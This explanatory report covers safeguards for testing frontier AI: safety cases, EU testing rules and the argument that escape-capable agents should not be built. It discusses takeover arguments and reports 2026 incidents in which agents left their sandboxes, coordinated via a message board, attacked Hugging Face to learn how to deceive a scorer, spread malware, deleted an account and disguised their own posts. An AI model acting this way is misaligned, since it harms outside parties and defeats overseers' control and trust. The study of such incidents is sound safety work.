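On 16 October, three American government agencies published similar advice, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise organisations to start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if their senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and to confirm that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. They also recommend using AI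 systems to probe containment only where an unexpected action could not harm critical systems.

### Safety cases before training

A developer may meet every item on a fixed checklist and still overlook a danger peculiar to the new model. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to a given context, so an argument made for one stage of testing may not hold at the next. An argument that a coding agent is safe in isolation may depend entirely on the isolation, so the developer needs a new argument before giving the agent to employees.

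On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a safety case before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). This moves the safety argument earlier, from a model's release to its training. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

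The guidelines also specify who should check the safety case. The financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the training team must write a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team must respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them. thezvi thought fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice but was unsure it would be enough.

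The requirement for a dissenting report may be the most valuable of these rules. A team that has spent months on a model will readily find reasons to continue and write them into its safety case, so someone must have the job of looking for reasons to stop.

### European rules on testing in real-world conditions

Companies and public testers adopted these reforms voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of the same precautions compulsory, but only for certain tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation.

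Article 57 provides one legal route for such tests, the regulatory sandbox, which is a programme of official supervision rather than an isolated computer. The company and a national authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system over a limited period. The plan may include supervised tests in real-world conditions. The authority can suspend the testing if the company cannot adequately reduce a serious risk.

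Article 60 allows companies to test a system outside a regulatory sandbox if it is intended for a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. A company that wants to try a recruitment program on real applicants must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

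The applicants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement can test without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved. The test may last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. The company can extend it for another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the program's decisions. An employer could therefore let the program recommend a rejection, but would have to be able to set the recommendation aside. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger immediately or else suspend or end the test.

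Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendments also sought to extend Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

These rules contain most elements of staged testing, but many of the tests that now worry developers seem to fall outside them. A general coding agent is not on the high-risk list unless its maker intends it for a listed use. A cyber evaluation in an isolated environment counts as laboratory testing, so the developer has no approved plan for real-world testing if the agent escapes. The consent rules protect people who take part in a test, but not outsiders harmed by an escaped agent. Other duties in the Act may apply to the most capable general-purpose models, but Article 60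 regulates a trial of a recruitment system far more closely than a test of an agent that could attack outside companies.

### Objections and replies

Some testers object that containment makes a test less realistic. An agent without internet access may fail at a task it could complete with access, so the tester may underestimate its abilities. Advocates of staging reply that a developer can add realism step by step, using decoys and authorised targets before live systems. Anthropic's rules allow this. When an evaluation needs the internet, the company works with the outside tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its limits. The reply is more convincing for abilities that decoys can bring out than for behaviour that appears only among real people.

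Staging also takes time and money. OpenAI's higher standards significantly delayed its research, according to Help Net Security, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covered. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and the AI Security Institute's highest-risk tests stopped for weeks, but both delays were short compared with the years a new drug may wait for approval. Still, a small developer with a hundred unusual ideas cannot write a safety case for each. The formalities should therefore match the candidate's reach, so that a harmless program on a disconnected laptop needs almost none. Better statistics can also help. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* mentions a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough.

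Competition makes the delay more harmful, because a cautious company may lose ground to a careless one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded on 30 November 2026 by proposing common capability thresholds for the whole industry. Before crossing a threshold, a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model reliably.

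The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a standard shared by all laboratories. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

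Another objection is that rules that apply only from release begin too late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns, as METR does, that a model could be stolen before release, and adds that a laboratory might release one by accident. Company rules have had the same gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models the company has released, but covers those it uses internally only in some cases.

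Advocates of staging can answer by starting the stages earlier, as OpenAI did with safety cases for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that those guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the company's November policy extends from research to release. CFG also points out that an agent that keeps learning after release may drift from the version its developer tested. Staging can address this only if the developer retests the agent after it changes. CFG also wants governments to decide that some systems are too risky to develop at all, and no sequence of stages would meet that demand.

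The most serious difficulty is that testers can misjudge which stage a candidate is ready for. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but they target a problem it now knows about. People also overrule correct warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, which kept the exercises in use for longer.

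A tester may be wrong about the environment, too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems. At that rate, a stage of 1,000 runs would have included no such case about 98% of the time. The commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a record of its configuration, so that testers who discover an error months later can identify the affected runs. Such records would help victims learn of the harm sooner, though they would not prevent it.

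Deadlines can distort the judgement as well. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring tests of its newest models. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule. The account relies on anonymous employees, though the New York Times saw the messages. It suggests that a decision rule is weak when the people applying it are also responsible for meeting the release date.

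One remedy is to give outsiders a role. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

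Public testers also depend on permission. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the AI Security Institute would not receive the two companies' new models for testing. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It has since withdrawn that request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), so the companies can again choose to share unreleased models with the institute.

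## The case that some systems should not be tested at all

Staged testing assumes that a developer can learn from a small, safe exposure whether a larger one would also be safe. Some researchers think this assumption fails for the most capable agents, because such an agent could behave well at every stage until it had a real chance to escape human control. They would forbid developers to build these agents, and therefore to test them, until someone finds a way to establish that they are safe.

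### Tests that are either dangerous or uninformative

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that some AI systems should not be tested at all. Its five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The proposal covers long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that such an agent produces plans and prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is an agent that developers train by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as possible over a long time.

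Suppose a company trains an agent of this kind and its staff control the reward. The agent can earn reward by doing its work, but if it is capable enough, it can earn more by taking over the mechanism that delivers the reward and preventing anyone from switching it off. Cohen assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it gathers information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. Cohen also assumes that a takeover is possible, that trying to tamper with the reward has no extreme downside, and that the agent cannot rule out in advance that tampering would earn it more. Cohen claims that an agent meeting all these conditions would probably escape, not that developers are likely to build one.

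Set out as numbered premises, the case against testing runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable long-term planning agent has a strong incentive to escape human control if it gets the opportunity.
2. To find out whether an agent would take such an opportunity, testers have to give it one, either real or simulated.
3. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it, and people may never regain control.
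4. If the opportunity is simulated, a sufficiently capable agent can recognise the test and will behave well, because good behaviour leads to its release.
5. Nobody yet has another way to show that such an agent is safe, such as a theory that reliably predicts what it will do.

Testing such an agent is therefore either dangerous or uninformative. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that developers should not be allowed to build one.

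The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Cohen accepts that testers can fool an agent for a time, but he thinks the method will fail without warning. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that simulated opportunities work on the best agents of the day, and none of those results would apply to the first agent that could recognise the simulation. Researchers have begun to measure how well present models recognise tests.

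The ban would apply to building these agents as well as testing them, which makes sense if the argument is right, since reinforcement learning is already a kind of test. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the rule from the *Science* article. Regulators would treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities, and would not permit a long-term planning agent in that class. The proposal also includes mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent anyone from secretly assembling the means to build one.

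Many systems would remain legal. Cohen would exempt a model that purely imitates people, however good it is, because a perfect imitation of a person acts only as competently as that person would. He concedes that someone might retrain an imitator towards another goal and bring out abilities it did not show as an imitator. In 2024, he described chatbots as mostly imitators with some weak reinforcement learning added. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the exemption would cover fewer of the leading systems.

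Cohen has also designed an agent that plans but has no reason to take over. It works with one person in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. Nothing it causes outside can affect that reward, so it gains nothing by seizing control there. The person can leave with whatever the agent has taught them. Cohen admits that this would be inconvenient for many businesses, which want agents that deal with the outside world all day.

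Early 2026 models were probably less capable than the systems Cohen has in mind, since METR doubted that they could make a rogue deployment highly robust. But METR did not expect this to last, so the ban could become relevant soon.

### A failure that leaves no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts more weight on irreversibility in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Engineers normally learn by failing, finding the fault and trying again. Yudkowsky thinks people could work out how to align very powerful AI this way if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects a misaligned system above a certain capability level to kill everyone, so developers would have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try".

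He grants that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems first, but he worries that some faults appear only in systems that are already dangerous. For example, a system has to be fairly capable before it can deliberately look more aligned than it is. If this fault emerges at a typical point, about half of the faults of very powerful AI will emerge later. Nobody has listed those faults, so this estimate is a guess, useful mainly for illustrating the difficulty. Developers could try to provoke the later faults early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every serious one, reproduce it in a weak system and find a remedy that still worked in a strong one.

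Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, illustrate the problem in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the forum discussion *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes. Suppose people are considering making their colleague Bob the dictator of their country, and they first make him the mock dictator of a town. If Bob behaves well, they have learned little, because the townspeople could still overpower him and refuse him the larger job. He will be able to order the army to intimidate parliament only once he really is dictator.

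An alignment researcher in the same discussion replied that developers will release a long series of models, each with slightly more capability and authority than the last. For the first sign of trouble to be a takeover, every earlier model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects to see progressively larger failures before then and to learn from them. Another participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions is dangerous only if the new conditions differ in a way that matters.

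Defenders of the argument answered that the ability to take over does matter, because it changes what an agent stands to gain from misbehaving. A developer may fix every fault it has seen and still not know whether its monitoring would catch an agent that was waiting for a chance to take over. The first real test of this comes when an agent can actually take over, and a developer whose monitoring fails then cannot improve it and try again. Others said that failures were already growing and that developers were patching them one at a time without solving the underlying problem.

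The incidents of 2026 support the researcher on one point, that at least some misaligned behaviour shows up early. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked or reached outside systems well before any agent could have taken over. It is not known whether the remedies will still work on much stronger agents. A review on Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to demand very strong evidence before a test that could be fatal, but it does not show how likely the test is to go wrong.

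In 2022, Yudkowsky also doubted that refusing to build such systems would be enough. Chips are widespread and algorithms keep improving, so he thought that if the leading companies held back, weaker ones would eventually build the same thing. In his view, restraint would only delay this unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. He and Soares now call it insane for any government to let developers push ahead as fast as they can, and MIRI has helped draft a treaty. Cohen would also rely on treaties with verification, or on denying other countries the hardware.

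### Why a thorough explorer ends in a trap

Cohen had earlier studied a similar problem mathematically. A reinforcement learning agent has to explore, which means trying unfamiliar actions to see what happens. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, because it can always get from any situation to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) worked out what happens without that assumption.

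In their model, the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its policy is the rule by which it picks the next action, given everything that has happened so far. The value of a policy, *V*, is the reward the agent can expect from now on, with distant rewards counting for less and the total scaled so that 1 is the maximum. *V*\* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

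*V*\* − *V* → 0

as time passes, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In the weak version, only the average of this gap over time has to shrink to zero.

This definition is less demanding than it sounds. The agent may make any number of mistakes on the way, and it counts as optimal once it is stuck in a trap, because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter make one assumption about the real environment, which is that no course of action leads to almost perfect reward for ever. They call this assumption No Heaven, and the real world probably meets it. They add that their results hold for every asymptotically optimal agent then known, even where the assumption fails.

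An agent that satisfies the definition must keep trying everything forever. Suppose it can press a red button whenever it likes, but stops after five presses. Now imagine another world that is identical to the real one until the sixth press, after which every reward is perfect. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it has no evidence against being in the imagined one, and it behaves identically in both. In the imagined world, a sixth press would always have given it a value of 1, but its own value stays below that and the gap never closes. The agent therefore fails the definition, which covers the imagined world as well as the real one. To satisfy it, the agent must press a sixth time, and the same reasoning applies after any number of presses. The proof also covers sequences of actions, provided that the agent can start them from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

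One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

It is easy to see where this leads if one action can be fatal. Let a green button pay 0.6 every time. The red button pays 0.5, except that each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, which then receives nothing for ever. The best policy is to press green every time. But the agent cannot rule out that the next red press will bring perfect rewards, so it keeps returning to the red button, though less and less often. Its chance of surviving *n* red presses is

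0.99^*n*

or 37% after 100 presses and less than 1% after 500. As the number of presses grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. The agent's destruction therefore has probability 1.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it becomes unable to take the fatal action, perhaps because someone removes the red button. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this incapacitation. An advanced agent in the real world that had no way to destroy itself would also have lost many other abilities, much as a hospital that takes away a patient's pen for safety also stops the patient from writing. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

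The theorem does not establish when the agent will be destroyed. If the agent pressed red at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, it would press about 28 times in its first trillion steps and have about a 75% chance of surviving them all. This schedule is too simple to meet the definition in every environment, but it shows that an agent certain to be destroyed eventually can still survive for a long time.

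### Mentee, an agent that explores through a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it needs to learn something, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert, and observes the results. The rest of the time, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

The hard part is deciding when to hand control to the mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to different accounts of how its environment works and how the mentor behaves. At each step, it calculates how much those probabilities would be likely to change if the mentor took charge for a while. The larger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, and its chance of handing over control falls towards zero. By then it can accurately predict how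 much reward it would get by following the mentor. If its own plans were earning less reward, it would notice and change them. In the long run, Mentee therefore does at least as well as its mentor and may do better.

The researchers tried this on a simulated grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward three times out of four, and others held a trap that took 30 points from the agent at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, while handing control to the mentor in only about 7% of its steps.

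In return, Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy. If the mentor never presses the red button, Mentee may never learn what the button does. If the button was in fact harmless and gave a high reward, Mentee would have wrongly rejected a good action. Mentee is also not completely safe, because it can still fall into a trap while following its own plan based on a mistaken belief. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. The mentor in the experiment had a perfect map of the traps, but no developer has a map showing which possible AI systems are dangerous.

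### From exploring agents to developers

In a forum discussion of the theorem in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a co-author said, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted party explore on the agent's behalf. This advice applies most directly to the candidate in a test. A developer should not run an agent that explores without limit anywhere it can take an action fatal to itself or to other people.

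Applying the theorem to the developer takes more care. A developer who tests candidates is also exploring. Each test is an action, and a catastrophic test is the trap. To guarantee that she would eventually find the best possible system, whatever the world is like, she would have to keep testing every candidate, including those that had already done serious damage. The theorem is a sound objection to that policy, but advocates of wide testing do not propose it. They want good systems from a limited number of trials, and they can drop a line of work at any time.

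A participant in the discussion raised a similar doubt about agents, arguing that people can do well without trying everything because they know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. The author answered that people are only fairly sure of that, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. He compared the cautious option to slowing science in certain areas because of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some discoveries could devastate civilisation once anyone makes them.

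A developer who needs no guarantee can weigh each test by what she expects to gain and lose. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example of an agent that does this. A safe action always pays 0.5. A doubtful one pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of one half that the date will never come. Rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step. At the outset, there is a 25% chance that the doubtful action already works, so the value of trying it once is at least

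0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. The value of another attempt is then at most about 0.455, and the agent does better to stop for good. It may miss a fortune, since the date could be step 101, but it has stopped for a sensible reason.

As the author pointed out in the discussion, the agent's choice depends entirely on the probabilities it started with. A developer who initially thinks catastrophe very unlikely will keep testing, one who thinks it fairly likely will stop early, and both can be reasoning correctly. The theorem therefore can't settle whether to test a particular AI system. It assumes that the agent can take a fatal action, which is what people disagree about.

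### Knowing which systems the ban covers

The ban in the *Science* article applies only to agents capable enough to escape. If running an agent were the only way to measure its capability, regulators would have to run a test that might be banned to find out whether the ban applied.

In his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen proposes estimating a system's capability from the resources used to train it. Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape, then work out how much computing and what kind of training could produce them. He calls this measure crude, and he would not say whether the computing limit, written as a power of ten, should have an exponent in the twenties or the thirties.

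At least a developer can do the calculation before training starts. Osogami gives a common rule of thumb, by which the number of operations needed to train a language model is

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵.

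But Osogami argues that much of an agent's ability now comes from the computing it does while running, when it searches through possible plans. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any change to its underlying model, so a limit on training would have missed all of its gains. Limiting the computing that agents do while running is also difficult, because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next, several people can run copies of it at once, and it is hard to say where training ends for an agent that keeps learning.

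Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow *T*. They would prohibit sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions, because nobody can be confident about their combined effect. This rule avoids the need to measure capability, but it is a form of staged testing and has the same weakness because, as Osogami notes, an agent might act harmlessly until a set date.

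Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence. This could help regulators recognise a long-term planner, but they would still need to judge whether it was capable enough to be dangerous.

Any workable line will therefore ban some systems that would have been safe and useful. Cohen accepts this and thinks better research could reduce such mistakes, but he isn't optimistic about drawing a tight boundary and doesn't think governments can wait for one. He thinks the rules should loosen as researchers learn to build planners that would decline a chance to escape. Critics can fairly reply that a ban with a vague boundary may last a long time, since much of what researchers know about capable agents comes from running them. Supporters of the ban would have to show that theory and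 experiments on weaker agents could supply the missing knowledge.

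## How much harm tests have done so far

The choice between wide testing, staged testing and a ban depends partly on how often tests have hurt people, and how badly. Companies have tested self-driving cars on public roads for well over a decade, and the cars have killed and injured people. In 2026, several organisations found that AI agents under test had attacked outsiders' computers. The agents are not known to have killed or injured anyone, but their testers often noticed the damage late and know much less than the car companies about how likely it was.

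### Self-driving cars on public roads

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its driving software with an operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it and the driving software from interfering with each other. It relied instead on the operator, who was looking at her phone. A few months earlier, the company had also cut the crew from two people to one. The board blamed both the operator's inattention and Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of operators.

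The Cruise injury in San Francisco is harder to call a test, because California had allowed the company to charge for driverless rides since August 2023. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as if after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise did not at first make the dragging clear to regulators. California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

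Waymo, a sister company of Google, has a much better safety record. In a 2025 paper, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Although Waymo analyzed its own record, outsiders can check the crash count because companies have to report such crashes to the federal road-safety agency.

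Even 56.7 million miles are too few to say much about deaths. Americans suffered about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, so human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been involved in about 0.7 deaths. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one death at the human rate, a company would need to drive about

3 ÷ (1.26 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 240 million miles

Waymo's figures also describe cars that had already had years of supervised driving. Uber's cars had covered only a few million test miles when one of them killed Herzberg, while human drivers go about 80 million miles for each death. That is a poor start, although a single death cannot establish a rate.

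### The agent tests of 2026

The agent incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers use to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually turn off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, to measure the most it can do.

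The details below come mainly from reports by the organisations that ran the tests: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

| Tester | Purpose | Safeguards off | Damage | Delay before detection | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
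| OpenAI, July | To measure the greatest hacking ability of its models | Misuse filters and other protections used in its products | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories | 8 days from the first code run on Hugging Face to the alert, and another day to make the connection | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
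| Anthropic, from January | To measure hacking ability before release | Misuse filters and the usual monitoring | Models broke into at least four organisations, copied private data and deleted a user's account | About 3 months for the April incident and 7 for the January one | The first three organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July; the fourth after August's discovery |
| AI Security Institute, 25–28 July | To compare an old and a new practice network | The developers' cyber filters | The institute found no resulting harm | Up to 3 days | GitHub and the people affected, then the public |

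Meta had a similar accident. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the message board. The on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop. By 4 July, the agents' activity had taken down an internal service. OpenAI revoked their access, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had not yet grasped the importance of the message board. A day later,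 agents had built a new one and were back on the internet.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with each other, and that about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's own account gave no such count, but the company called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

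The attackers were between 0.7% and 7% of all the agents launched, depending on how many agents "tens of thousands" means, but they were 58% of the agents that used the message board. This doesn't prove that contact turned well-behaved agents into attackers, because the agents that found the board were mostly those already looking for a way to cheat. But contact did organise them, with one agent acting as coordinator and handing out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

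OpenAI and METR differ slightly on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that, within hours of making contact, the agents could already produce the answers. The agents expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

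Besides breaching Hugging Face, the agents misused an account at an unnamed service and broke into an application that a customer was running on the computing platform Modal. They also attacked OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

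Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. It discovered its part in the attack three days later, when credentials its agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face knew had been stolen.

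### Anthropic's four incidents

Irregular, the testing firm whose setup error had left models connected to the internet, built all the evaluations involved in Anthropic's incidents. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access.

The most serious of the first three incidents, in Anthropic's view, involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, the model failed to break into its fictional target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company instead and obtained several hundred rows of live data. In one run, it also deleted a user's account.

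Another model, Mythos 5, published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that downloads new software to check it for viruses. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The model did not know the company existed when it published the software.

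An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets before breaking into one company's application. It stopped on its own after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It then got into a third party's machine, changed settings there and read one person's private information. The session ended only because the model used up its allotted computing.

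Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

### The British institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute tested seven models in 122 runs and later identified 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond what it had intended. The worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people, which the institute had never seen an agent do.

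One model was responsible for most of this.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. That figure is imprecise because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but even if those runs had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

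### What the incidents had in common

Many of the agents were working on tasks that they could not complete as intended. In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. That is 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. At the AI Security Institute, errors in the instructions led some agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. This was not the whole explanation, since agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

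Impossible tasks are more dangerous when the agent has no way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise as soon as it lost its target, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. It tried to quit seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic later replayed parts of the internal research model's run with one change, a command that let the model end the task without penalty if it could justify doing so. When the replay started at the point where its target had failed, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, with the model already considering whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of the replays. Such a command is easy to add, and it seems to work best before the agent has started looking for alternatives.

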